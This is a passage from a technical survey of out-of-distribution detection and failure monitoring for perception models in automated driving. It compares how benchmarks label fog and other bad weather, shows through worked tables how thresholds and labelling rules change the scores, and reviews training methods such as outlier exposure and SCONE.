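The labels can still be used in tests, where the true answers are available. The other positions have the same limitation, because on the road there is also no label showing that the animal ahead belongs to a new class. The evidence is discouraging on the more important question of whether a monitor that does well on labelled tests also does well on the road.

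Engineers have to choose a monitor's threshold before they know what the car will meet. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied this choice with error-based labels, 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor, and nine kinds of threat, such as blur or new classes. Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on ordinary images plus examples of the threat being tested. Adding a broad mixture of other threats did not make up for missing those examples, and for an unknown threat, tuning on ordinary images alone worked best. In published results, researchers often assume more knowledge than an operator would have, either by tuning on the tested threat or by reporting an AUROC, which needs no threshold.

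Right and wrong answers also become harder to tell apart as conditions get worse. Zhu and Zhang, who use error-based labels for both kinds of shift, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on mixtures of corrupted images and new classes. With ordinary training, the AUROC for finding the classifier's failures fell from 89.5% at the mildest level of corruption to 84.6% at the third. With their method, which combines one small add-on trained for corruption with another trained for new classes, it fell only from 93.7% to 91.6%. They use separate add-ons because training a network to detect new classes made its errors on corrupted images harder to find.

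### What counts as one error when there are many boxes

"Right" and "wrong" are clear enough for a classifier that gives one answer per image. They are less clear for an object detector, which may draw 18 good boxes, one badly placed box and one box around a shadow, but miss a pedestrian at the kerb.

Researchers first have to decide when a predicted box is accurate enough to count as correct. They usually measure its overlap with the true box by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels to the side, the boxes share a strip 30 pixels wide and together span 50 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. The prediction is correct at the common threshold of 0.5 but an error at the 0.7 threshold that Dario and colleagues use for landing aircraft.

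The next choice is what the label applies to. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) assigns each predicted box to one of six types: correct, wrong class, wrong position, wrong class and position, duplicate, or background mistaken for an object. These labels are precise, but a missed pedestrian has no box to label, so the method has to count misses separately.

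The alternative is to label the whole frame. In *LFA*, a method that predicts failures from a detector's internal signals, Keser and Knoll (2026) count a frame as an error if the detector misses even one annotated object. They don't base labels on average precision, a common overall measure of detection quality, because averaging over classes can hide a single missed object. Dario and colleagues use a stricter rule that also counts an image as wrong if it contains one false box.

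Strict labels mark a large share of ordinary frames as errors. If a street contains ten objects and a detector finds each with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, it misses at least one in 26% of frames. A monitor that predicted these labels perfectly would flag all of those frames, often because the detector missed a parked car far down the road. Actual monitors are far from perfect. LFA had an AUROC between 72% and 91%, depending on the dataset and the object detector.

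The annotations contain errors as well. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had at least 11 people judge each object in four standard datasets. The number of annotated objects rose by 40% on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and by 60% on KITTI, one of the two driving datasets that Keser and Knoll used. If the annotators overlooked a distant pedestrian, the frame counts as correct when the model misses her too, and detecting her counts as a false positive.

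The 60% figure overstates the problem for nearby objects. It includes regions that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled, and most of the added objects are small. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators largely agreed on, the missing ones amount to only 2.4% of the original annotations. Error-based labels are therefore fairly reliable for a pedestrian close to the car and much less reliable for one far away.

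Even a perfectly accurate error label doesn't show how a mistake affects the vehicle. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a monitor separately on all perception errors and on hazardous ones, since many errors have no effect. A correct output can also arrive too late to be useful. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), driving models completed more than 91% of their routes when the added delay was at most 100 milliseconds, but less than 9% when it was 200 milliseconds.

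### Judging sets of inputs instead of single ones

Several of these difficulties are smaller if the label applies to a set of inputs rather than to each one. Guérin and colleagues also mention this option, in which a set of images counts as OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a minimum the user chooses. With a minimum of 75%, the brightened images are acceptable at factor 2 and OOD at factor 3. With a minimum of 90%, only the originals are acceptable.

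Lucky guesses matter less here because they average out. A model that guesses between two equally common diagnoses gets about half of the set right, which is below any sensible accuracy floor. An update changes the label only if it moves the accuracy across the floor. The floor also puts a number on "reliable operating conditions", although someone still has to choose that number.

The method only works if engineers group images into sets by the conditions that affect the model, and they may not know in advance which conditions those are. Suppose a model is right about 95% of 900 clear images and 40% of 100 foggy ones. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is 89.5%, so the full set meets an 80% minimum even though the model gets most of the foggy images wrong.

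Sets of inputs also make run-time monitoring easier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends checking for both single unusual inputs and shifts in the data as a whole. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes Detectron, a method for finding harmful shifts without knowing any true answers. It trains further classifiers to agree with the deployed one on familiar data but disagree with it on a new, unlabelled set. Disagreeing is difficult when the new set lies within what the model has learned. If the classifiers disagree easily, the training data did not determine the answers, and the deployed model's predictions on that set are suspect.

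Even a poor detector becomes useful when its flags are counted over many images. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor that runs in hardware, flagged only 13.6% of house-number images shown to a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 1.03% of ordinary images. That is far too unreliable for judging one image. Over 100 images, though, it would raise about 14 flags on house numbers and one on ordinary images. If the images were independent, an alarm that sounds at six flags would catch more than 99% of the house-number sets and go off for fewer than one ordinary set in 1,000.

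Successive camera frames are not independent, so a car would need more frames to reach the same confidence. Even 100 frames take more than three seconds at 30 frames a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 46 metres in that time. This is fast enough to detect that the car has driven into a fog bank, but too slow to help when a pedestrian is already 20 metres ahead.

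## How the choice changes benchmark labels and scores

A detector's published score depends on how researchers label the test images as well as on the detector itself. Suppose a test has 1,000 images: 400 of known classes on clear days, 400 of known classes in fog and 200 of new classes. One classifier and one detector produce these results:

| Group | Images | Classified correctly | Flagged | Flagged although correct | Flagged and wrong |
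|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes, clear | 400 | 380 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Known classes, fog | 400 | 240 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| New classes | 200 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

This doesn't give a score yet, because nobody has decided what the detector should have done with the fog. The three positions, together with the older habit of leaving such images out, give four different results:

| Rule for the foggy images | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
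|---|---|---|
| Left out of the test | 150 of 200 = 75% | 20 of 400 = 5% |
| Count as ID | 150 of 200 = 75% | 220 of 800 = 27.5% |
| Count as OOD | 350 of 600 = 58.3% | 20 of 400 = 5% |
| Labelled by whether the model is right | 280 of 380 = 73.7% | 90 of 620 = 14.5% |

Leaving out the foggy inputs makes the detector look best on both numbers, but it behaves the same way in all four rows. It passes 630 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and discards 90 correct ones.

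A perfect score also means something different under each rule:

| Detector | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect if fog counts as ID | 180 | 0 |
| Perfect if fog counts as OOD | 20 | 240 |
| Perfect if labels follow model error | 0 | 0 |
| The detector in the example | 100 | 90 |

If the test leaves out fog, a perfect score doesn't show how the detector responds to it, and the detector could behave as described in either of the first two rows.

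The detector in the example has a false-alarm rate of 27.5% under the full-spectrum rule, but it can be more useful than one with a perfect score under that rule. Suppose a wrong answer does 1.5 times as much harm as losing a correct one. The detector in the example then causes 240 units of harm, while each of the first two perfect detectors causes 270.

### The mix of images and the choice of threshold

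The number of foggy images in the test is also arbitrary. The next table shows the results of changing only that number, with the same classifier and detector. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Rule for the foggy images | 40 foggy images | 400 foggy images | 4,000 foggy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as ID | 75% / 9.1% | 75% / 27.5% | 75% / 45.9% |
| Count as OOD | 70.8% / 5% | 58.3% / 5% | 51.2% / 5% |
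| Labelled by whether the model is right | 72.9% / 4.5% | 73.7% / 14.5% | 74.7% / 29.1% |

Error-based labels don't solve this problem. With these labels, the detector's false-alarm rate still rises more than sixfold across the table, because it flags a third of the correct answers in fog but hardly any on clear days. So a single false-alarm rate is useful only to an operator whose roads are about as foggy as those in the test.

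The threshold matters at least as much. Suppose the OOD scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the original threshold flags 5% of clear images, 50% of foggy ones and 75% of new classes. Engineers could have set the threshold on other data:

| How engineers set the threshold | Clear images flagged | Foggy images flagged | New classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| To flag 5% of clear images | 5% | 50% | 75% |
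| To flag 5% of clear and foggy images together | 0.2% | 10% | 27% |
| To flag 95% of new classes | 25% | 83% | 95% |

Adding fog to the data used to set the threshold cuts the detection rate for new classes from 75% to 27%, even though the scores haven't changed. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, but it still depends on how fog is labeled. With these curves, it is 95% if fog is left out of the test, 82% if fog counts as ID and 90% if fog counts as OOD.

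### Removing changed appearance from a new-class test

The invented test puts foggy images and new classes in separate groups, but real tests often mix the two kinds of change. Wang and colleagues point out that when researchers test an ImageNet classifier on Places, a collection of scene photographs, both content and appearance change. A detector can then score well by responding to either one.

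Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test that changes the content and keeps the appearance as constant as possible. They took its images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the 1,000 classes of standard ImageNet. Both came from the same collection procedure, so a photograph from one of the unused classes should look much like an ordinary ImageNet photograph. They then narrowed down the classes in four steps:

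1. They removed the 1,000 known classes and every broader or narrower category. "Ice cream" is a known class, so "frozen dessert" had to go.
2. They removed all living things, because the label hierarchy treats these inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, which are a known class, but the hierarchy doesn't connect the two.
3. They removed classes that might only be variants of what the classifier has learned. A classifier that separates dogs from vehicles may really have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and a cat would then be a familiar kind of thing with an unusual appearance.
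4. They compared the remaining candidates with similar known classes by eye. Violas went because they look like violins, and aqualungs went because almost every picture of one shows a scuba diver, which is a known class.

Selecting the classes visually took 20 hours, and a final check of the images took another six, leaving 31,807 images in 637 classes. The second step makes this unusually clean test of new content less useful to anyone interested in roads, because the test contains no animals, including moose.

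Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky then compared nine OOD scores, averaging each one's results over 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the AUROC for six of these scores. OpenImage-O is an earlier set of new-class images from a different source.

| Score | Ordinary ImageNet against OpenImage-O | Ordinary ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | The same images, labelled by model error | ImageNet-R (accept) against ImageNet-OOD (flag) |
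|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 40.4% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 84.8% | 36.3% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% | 46.2% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats the maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD it is 0.3 points behind, and the largest gain by any newer score is 0.9 points. Much of the apparent progress therefore seems to have come from detecting changes in appearance. Among the images on which the scores disagreed most, ViM tended to flag pictures dominated by texture and ASH-B those containing text.

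The newer scores' lead could also have shrunk because ImageNet-OOD is harder, since the maximum softmax probability lost almost five points as well. To test this, the researchers sorted the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R and the images in ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance from the nearest ordinary ImageNet image, measured with a separate network trained without labels. At the same distance, Energy, ViM and ReAct (another newer score) detected the renditions more easily than the new classes, while the maximum softmax probability showed no significant difference. This is fairly good evidence that the newer scores respond more strongly to style than to content.

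Zooming in on a photograph can be enough to make a detector reject it, even when the classifier still labels it correctly. In one example, the classifier recognized an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and Energy, ViM and ReAct each rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in, the classifier was still right, with 98% confidence, which was higher than its confidence on 95.3% of the new-class images. But Energy now rated the ostrich as more familiar than only 83.7% of them, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%. At a threshold that flags 75% of new-class images, ViM and ReAct would reject the zoomed photograph.

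With the maximum softmax probability, the same threshold discards 18% of the correctly classified ordinary images, 42% of the correctly classified images in ImageNet-R and 54% of those in ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted images. With ViM, it discards 22%, 69% and 85%. An engineer who chose ViM for its results on OpenImage-O and set the threshold using images of new classes would lose most of the classifier's correct answers in bad conditions.

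The researchers also computed the scores using untrained networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing about any class, so detection should be no better than chance. It was at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but blurred images tended to score as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Some of the response to appearance apparently comes from the network's structure and the scoring formula rather than from training.

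Even the small remaining gains come from the maximum logit rating misclassified ordinary images as more familiar. It separates these images from new classes better than the maximum softmax probability does (61.8% against 54.7%), but is slightly worse at separating correctly classified ordinary images from new classes (86.3% against 86.9%). For a classifier that is right 76% of the time, the first difference raises AUROC by about 1.7 points and the second lowers it by about 0.5. This counts as progress under the class rule but as a step backwards under error-based labels, since it is better for a vehicle not to trust the misclassified images.

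All 13 networks are conventional and were trained on ImageNet, so the results may not carry over to detectors built on vision-language models. The results are still a good reason to check whether the new classes in any new-class test also look different.

### How driving benchmarks label weather and light

Driving benchmarks usually label pixels or lidar points instead of whole images. A network assigns a class to every pixel, a task called semantic segmentation, and a detector marks the pixels that belong to unknown objects. Many of these benchmarks use the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from central Europe.

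Two of the older tests, LostAndFound and Fishyscapes, don't test the effect of weather because their real road scenes are all from clear days. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) had to account for weather in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. They define an anomaly as an object that fits none of the trained classes, so a car in a new colour isn't one. If a strong change in conditions makes a region ambiguous, they mark it "void" and leave it out of the score.

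Their benchmark also has an obstacle task, in which a detector should mark anything on the road that a car can't drive over, whether or not it belongs to a known class. This avoids the dispute, because a pedestrian on a foggy road is an obstacle for the same reason as the moose, whether or not fog makes her unfamiliar. The 327 test images include some taken at night and in snow, and road that only looks different counts as normal. But Chan and colleagues excluded another 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather, such as snowstorms, from their experiments. These were about a fifth of the images they had for this task, and they were left out because they differed so much from the training data.

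Such exclusions are reasonable if nobody can tell what an image shows, but they can make a system look better than it is, because a car on the road can't leave those images out. In the invented test, the classifier is right on 60% of the 400 foggy images. If the organizers drop the 100 with the densest fog, of which it gets only 10 right, its accuracy in fog rises to 77%.

These older tests are still in use. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares its method with earlier methods on Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly, another set of images taken on clear days.

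#### The same foggy photographs with opposite labels

Adverse-weather datasets are built on the assumption that a network should recognize known classes in any weather. *ACDC* (2021) contains street images recorded in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, and scores how well a network segments them. The images come from Switzerland, where the geography is similar to that of Cityscapes, so a drop in accuracy should come from the visual conditions and not the location. *ACDC* also includes a measure that accounts for the network's uncertainty.

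*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that used the ACDC scenes and had two separate scores. The semantic score covers known classes under fog, darkness, rain, snow and artificial effects. It combines accuracy with several measures of whether the network is less confident about the pixels it gets wrong, which amounts to error-based labelling. It excludes pixels hidden by the brightest part of a lens flare. The OOD score covers only the detection of unknown objects. Fog therefore never counts as an anomaly in this competition, but a network loses points if it is confidently wrong in fog.

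Keeping the scores apart turned out to be informative, because they were uncorrelated across the submissions (a correlation of −0.05). Two versions of one large model illustrate this:

| Final stage of the network | Known pixels flagged when 95% of unknown-object pixels are detected | Wrong pixels missed when 5% of correct pixels are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 4.5% | 63.6% |
| Simple linear layer | 15.3% | 37.6% |

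Mask2Former, which predicts a separate mask for each object or region, was much better at finding unknown objects and much worse at finding its own mistakes. The competition labels both scores "FPR@95", although one counts needless flags and the other counts missed errors. The official ranking uses the harmonic mean of the two scores, which penalizes a model that does badly on either. But someone who saw only the score for unknown objects (OOD) would choose Mask2Former for a car that also has to drive in fog, despite its weakness at finding its own mistakes.

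In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) give the ACDC photographs the opposite label. They count clear-weather images as ID and images taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow as OOD. Artificial fog, raindrops on the lens and lens flare also count as OOD. Their monitor passes each whole image through a large pretrained vision model and estimates how common the image's features are in the training data.

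With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, one of Keser and colleagues' strongest combinations missed 35% of the rainy images but no more than 8% of those taken in fog, at night or in snow. It missed 36% of images with light artificial fog and none with dense artificial fog. By their standards, these are good results. Under the full-spectrum rule, the monitor's flags on these images would be false alarms, at a rate of at least 92% in fog, at night and in snow.

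They also checked whether the flags were related to errors. They ran three Cityscapes-trained segmentation networks on street scenes from India and kept only the images their monitor rated most familiar. Keeping the top quarter raised one network's mean IoU (averaged over classes) from 43.6% to 49.4%. The monitor does find harder images, but this gain of about six points required discarding three quarters of the images.

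#### Newer tests with more weather

Three recent benchmarks return to the rule that only objects can be anomalies, and add more weather. For *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 250 images in clear weather and 218 in bad conditions, including fog, blizzards and sandstorms. An object counts as an anomaly if it belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, is in the driving area or could move there, and is large or heavy enough for a collision to matter. An unknown object that fails either of the last two conditions is labelled void. The label therefore depends partly on danger, but only for objects, so fog counts as normal however dangerous it is.

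In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce street scenes in six kinds of weather and light, then inserted objects such as sofas and dogs. Only the inserted objects count as anomalies. For all four detectors and all six types of scene, the false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate was higher in bad conditions than in clear ones, but by no more than two percentage points. Their introduction gives a larger average increase, from 7.8% to 11.0%, which their detailed results don't support. The detailed results probably understate the effect of real weather, because Liu and colleagues chose test images partly for the clarity of their annotations, which would tend to remove scenes where fog or darkness hides the object.

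*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) records real objects with sensors that include a lidar and six cameras. The dataset covers clear and cloudy days, night, rain and snow, but not fog. All five conditions occur in the training data, so a snowy street is in-distribution by almost any definition. The detector should flag only unknown objects on the road or right beside it, not permanent fixtures further away.

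The rules compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Label for a scene in bad weather or darkness |
|---|---|
| LostAndFound, Fishyscapes | None, because the real scenes are all from clear days |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Normal if moderate, void if ambiguous, left out of the experiments if extreme |
| *ACDC* | Normal, with known classes to recognize |
| BRAVO challenge | Normal, but the network should be less confident where it is wrong |
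| Keser and colleagues | OOD |
| Xia and colleagues | Normal |
| *ClimaOoD* | Normal |
| *DriveOSS* | Normal, and present in the training data |

### What a score needs before it can serve as safety evidence

A detector can have a good AUROC and still be unusable, as the results of Yan and colleagues show. Their best method, LIDO, had an AUROC of 91.7%. They set its threshold to detect 95% of unknown points in one set of recordings, then applied it unchanged to recordings from other places. There its IoU for unknown objects was only 1.07%, or roughly 90 wrongly flagged points for every correctly flagged one. The wrong flags also cut its mean IoU for known classes from 41% to 23%. Fixing the threshold before the test exposed these failures, and any score offered as safety evidence should be measured the same way. The developer should also state which data they used to set the threshold, and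 whether those data included the kind of shift under test. Keser and colleagues, for example, describe their method as unsupervised but use a few OOD samples to set the threshold for deployment.

The most useful thing a benchmark could publish is a table like the one at the start of this section, showing how many predictions were right and wrong in each condition and how many of each the detector flagged. A reader who disagrees with the benchmark's rule for fog could then compute the rates under another rule, or weight the conditions by how often they occur on a particular route. The table needs to name the model version, because an update changes the numbers. It also needs a row for excluded images, explaining why they were left out and, if possible, what the system did with them.

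Results for each condition matter because an average can hide a complete failure in one of them. Clear weather supplies 77% of the unknown points in the *DriveOSS* test, and night supplies less than 4%. A detector could miss every unknown object at night and still have a detection rate of 96%.

The number of independent recordings matters too. The night part of that test has 357 frames, but they come from only two sequences, and successive frames show nearly the same scene. A detector that works on only half of all night drives would succeed on both sequences about one time in four. Yan and colleagues warn against treating good scores as proof that a system is ready for use, because their dataset covers a limited range of places, sensors and objects.

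## Whether one model can both generalize and detect

A system that recognized the pedestrian in fog and also reported the fog would satisfy most people on both sides of the dispute. Whether one network can do both depends partly on whether the two goals are logically compatible and partly on how researchers train it.

### Why identical features hide the fog

Let $\phi(x)$ be the features a network computes from an image $x$, and consider any OOD score that depends only on those features, $S(x) = s(\phi(x))$. Let $x$ show a scene in clear air and $x'$ the same scene in fog. If the network is perfectly invariant to fog, then $\phi(x') = \phi(x)$, and so

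$$S(x') = s(\phi(x')) = s(\phi(x)) = S(x)$$

The two images get the same score, so at any threshold the detector flags both or neither. If this holds for every scene in a test, the detection rate for fog equals the false-alarm rate on clear images, and the AUROC is 50%. This also applies to the maximum softmax probability, because the network computes its logits from the features. Fitting $s$ to labelled foggy images wouldn't help, however many there were.

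A model that handles fog perfectly in this way loses the signal it needs to flag fog, but it can still flag the moose. A moose in fog would have the same features as a moose in clear air, and nothing in the proof implies that those features resemble a pedestrian's. Invariance to fog therefore makes full-spectrum detection easier.

A fog detector can still use signals from outside the network's features. Fog lowers the contrast of the raw image, and its droplets reflect lidar pulses. DISC, the method of Jaziri and colleagues, compares noisy and cleaned-up versions of the image, so making the classifier invariant would not weaken DISC.

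Dense fog also limits how invariant a network can be. In the earlier example, a hidden pedestrian and an empty road produce the same grey image, and so the same features. Those features can't match the features of both scenes in clear air unless the network confuses pedestrians with empty road there too. If they match those of the empty road in clear air, the network misses the pedestrian, and no score computed from its features can reveal the error.

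### When invariance is only partial

Real networks are only partly invariant, so some signal usually remains. Suppose a detector's scores for clear images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and fog raises the average score without changing the spread. If fog raises the average by 2, the AUROC is 92%, and at a 5% false-alarm rate the detector flags 64% of foggy images. If better training reduces that rise to 0.5, the AUROC falls to 64% and the detector flags only 13%. Averly and Chao's results fit this pattern, since their detector rejected fewer drawings when the classifier was a CLIP model that labelled more of them correctly.

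The location of the invariance within the network also matters. A network could have a feature that measures haze but give it no weight when computing the logits. Fog would then have no effect on its predictions, so the maximum softmax probability could not detect fog, but a score computed from the features still could. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that using a model's predictive distribution to signal covariate shift is at odds with good design, because engineers choose architectures and augmentations to keep that distribution stable. This is a strong objection to output-based scores but a weaker one to feature-based scores.

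Ordinary training doesn't specifically encourage a network to keep a haze feature, or any other feature that doesn't help it separate the trained classes. In one of the paper's experiments, a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks was tested on pictures of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The proof about fog also applies to new classes, because no score can separate a dog from a cat if their features are identical.

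The researchers trained a linear classifier on labelled features to distinguish ordinary ImageNet photographs from new-class images, in order to estimate how much signal the features contain. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a non-linear score might find differences that a linear one misses.

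### The cost of training on outliers

One way to improve detection is to show the network examples of new classes during training. This is called outlier exposure, and it adds a second term to the usual training loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{ID}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term, and $u$ gives every class the same probability. A network that distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists and cars would learn to assign each class a probability of 33% when shown a sofa. But this training could also lower its confidence on a pedestrian who looks unusual.

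*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares two versions of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with outlier exposure, meaning that it also learned from a set of outlier photographs ($\alpha = 0.5$). Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The paper reports that accuracy fell by more than 10%, averaged over three training runs, on images of the same classes that came from other collections or had artificial corruptions.

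Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call this the "sensitive-robust dilemma" and offer a theoretical explanation. They prove a lower bound on the loss for known classes under changed appearance:

$$\text{loss on shifted images} \;\geq\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{L_{\text{reg}} - \log K}\Big] - 2d$$

Here $C$ is a constant for the given networks and data, $K$ is the number of classes, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ measures how far the network's predictions on new classes are from an even split. When the split is exactly even, $L_{\text{reg}}$ reaches its minimum of $\log K$, which makes the middle term zero and the bound as high as possible. The last term, $d$, measures how differently networks of this type can behave on shifted images of known classes and on new classes.

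The theorem doesn't prove that the dilemma is unavoidable. If a network can treat a foggy pedestrian and a moose very differently, $d$ is large and the bound may be too low to matter. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that $d$ is limited in practice because new classes are so varied that some resemble known ones. That is plausible, but it depends on the data and the network. The actual loss also doesn't have to rise when its lower bound does.

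Zhang, Feng and colleagues designed their own method, DUL, to avoid the conflict by separating two kinds of uncertainty, so that a network can register an input as unfamiliar without spreading its probability more evenly over the classes. They report that DUL had the best detection of the methods they compared and, unlike the others, did not lose accuracy on noisy images relative to ordinary training. Zhu and Zhang's separate add-ons, one for corruption and one for new classes, follow a similar strategy.

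### SCONE: learning from unlabelled deployment data

An operator usually has plenty of recordings from the road but few labels for them. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, proposed using such recordings to improve recognition and detection together. They describe the unlabelled data as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1 - \pi_c - \pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{semantic}}$$

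$\pi_c$ is the share of unlabelled images that show known classes with a changed appearance, and $\pi_s$ is the share that show new classes. In the main experiment, $\pi_c$ was one half and $\pi_s$ was one tenth, and the training method had no information about which images were which.

Their method, SCONE, uses an energy with the opposite sign to the energy score described earlier, so familiar inputs have low values. The clear-day pedestrian with logits of 5, 1 and 0 has an energy of about −5. The detector flags an input if its energy is above zero. Training then works as follows:

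1. The method tries to raise the energy of as many unlabelled images as possible above zero.
2. It requires nearly all labelled training images to have an energy below a negative number $\eta$, called the margin.
3. It also requires the classifier to remain accurate on the labelled images.

With $\eta = 0$, this method is the same as an earlier one called WOODS. The first step then pushes the detection boundary up against the labelled images, which leaves many shifted images on the wrong side. Their logits shrink, and the classifier starts to misclassify them. A margin of −10 forces the labelled images far below the boundary, and shifted images with similar features tend to move with them.

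Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with noisy versions of its images as the shifted group and house numbers as the new classes:

| Margin $\eta$ | Accuracy on noisy images | Accuracy on ordinary images | House numbers missed at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.8% | 94.9% | 2.1% |
| −2 | 58.5% | 95.0% | 3.2% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 94.7% | 10.9% |
| −20 | 84.6% | 94.8% | 19.0% |

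A margin of −10 raised accuracy on noisy images by 32 points but increased the share of missed house numbers fivefold. A larger margin only made detection worse. The pattern was the same on a 100-class version of ImageNet. SCONE classified 65.3% of noisy images correctly, compared with 44.5% for WOODS, but it missed 27.1% of new-class images, compared with 10.5% for WOODS.

Bai and colleagues choose the margin without labels, by looking for a sudden drop in the share of unlabelled images that the detector flags. With no margin, it flagged 58% of them, close to the 60% that were either shifted or new. With a margin of −10, it flagged 17%.

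#### Why the margin helps, and what it lets through

For two classes, they also prove a condition under which the margin works. Suppose every shifted image has features within a distance $\delta$ of some training image of the same class, and the difference between the two logits changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If every training image meets the constraints and

$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta$$

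then the model classifies every shifted image correctly and accepts it. For example, let $L = 2$ and $\delta = 3$, so the margin must be below about −3.7. A margin of −4 keeps the logits of each training image at least 6.6 apart. Moving to the shifted image can change that difference by at most 6, so the right class still wins.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because doubling all of a network's logits can lower its energies but also doubles $L$. The proof shows that the detector accepts the shifted image without using the image's class. The detector would therefore also accept a moose whose features lie within $\delta$ of a training pedestrian's, which may help explain why a larger margin lets through more new classes.

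The fairest comparison for SCONE is with a network that never learned from the unlabelled data. With ordinary training, that network classified 75.1% of noisy images correctly and, using the energy score, missed 35.6% of house numbers. SCONE was more accurate and missed fewer house numbers. Its advantage in detection was much smaller when the new classes were photographs of scenes, where it missed 37.6% and the ordinary network missed 40.1%.

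Methods that treated the whole mixture as outliers did much worse. Outlier exposure reached only 37.6% accuracy on noisy images in the test with house numbers, because training lowered the network's confidence on the images it later had to classify.

Like S-PUNA, SCONE has a large advantage in these tests because its unlabelled data contain the same kind of noise as the test data and new classes from the same source.

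### Successors to SCONE

In AHA, a 2024 method from some of the same researchers, people label selected images where shifted known classes and new classes are hardest to tell apart. This is a sensible use of human effort, because unlabelled data alone can't determine whether an odd-looking shape in the fog is a pedestrian or a moose. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that AHA outperformed SCONE.

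Naiknaware and colleagues address a different weakness of SCONE, its assumption of a fixed environment. Their method, Temp-SCONE, trains a model on one period after another and penalizes it when its confidence changes too much between periods. They tested it on photographs from ten successive periods and on US school portraits spanning a century, with added noise as the covariate shift.

Under this gradual drift, Temp-SCONE was generally more accurate than SCONE on noisy images. Detection also improved in later periods with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, but results with a conventional network were mixed. With four unrelated datasets in sequence instead of gradual drift, the penalty made no difference. Both methods became much worse at detecting new classes after the first dataset, and their accuracy fell.

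Gradual drift resembles the change of seasons, while the sequence of unrelated datasets is more like driving into fog. Steady confidence is also desirable only if accuracy is steady. If a model's accuracy falls from 95% in clear air to 60% in fog, its confidence should fall too.

### Following a drifting stream

Other methods adapt during use instead of during training. DART, the method in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts only the detector. It works on batches of unlabelled images:

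1. In the first batch, it uses the maximum softmax probability to divide the images provisionally into known and new classes.
2. It averages the features of each group, which gives two reference points called prototypes.
3. It scores each image in the next batch by its distance to the two prototypes. An image at distance 2 from the "known" prototype and 6 from the "new" one scores $1 - 2/(2+6) = 0.75$, where a higher score means more familiar.
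4. It divides the batch again using these scores, discards outliers, and moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards its group's new average.
5. Every tenth batch, it checks against the maximum softmax probability whether the two prototypes have changed places, and swaps them back if so.

The method repeats this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because noise and blur damage different layers.

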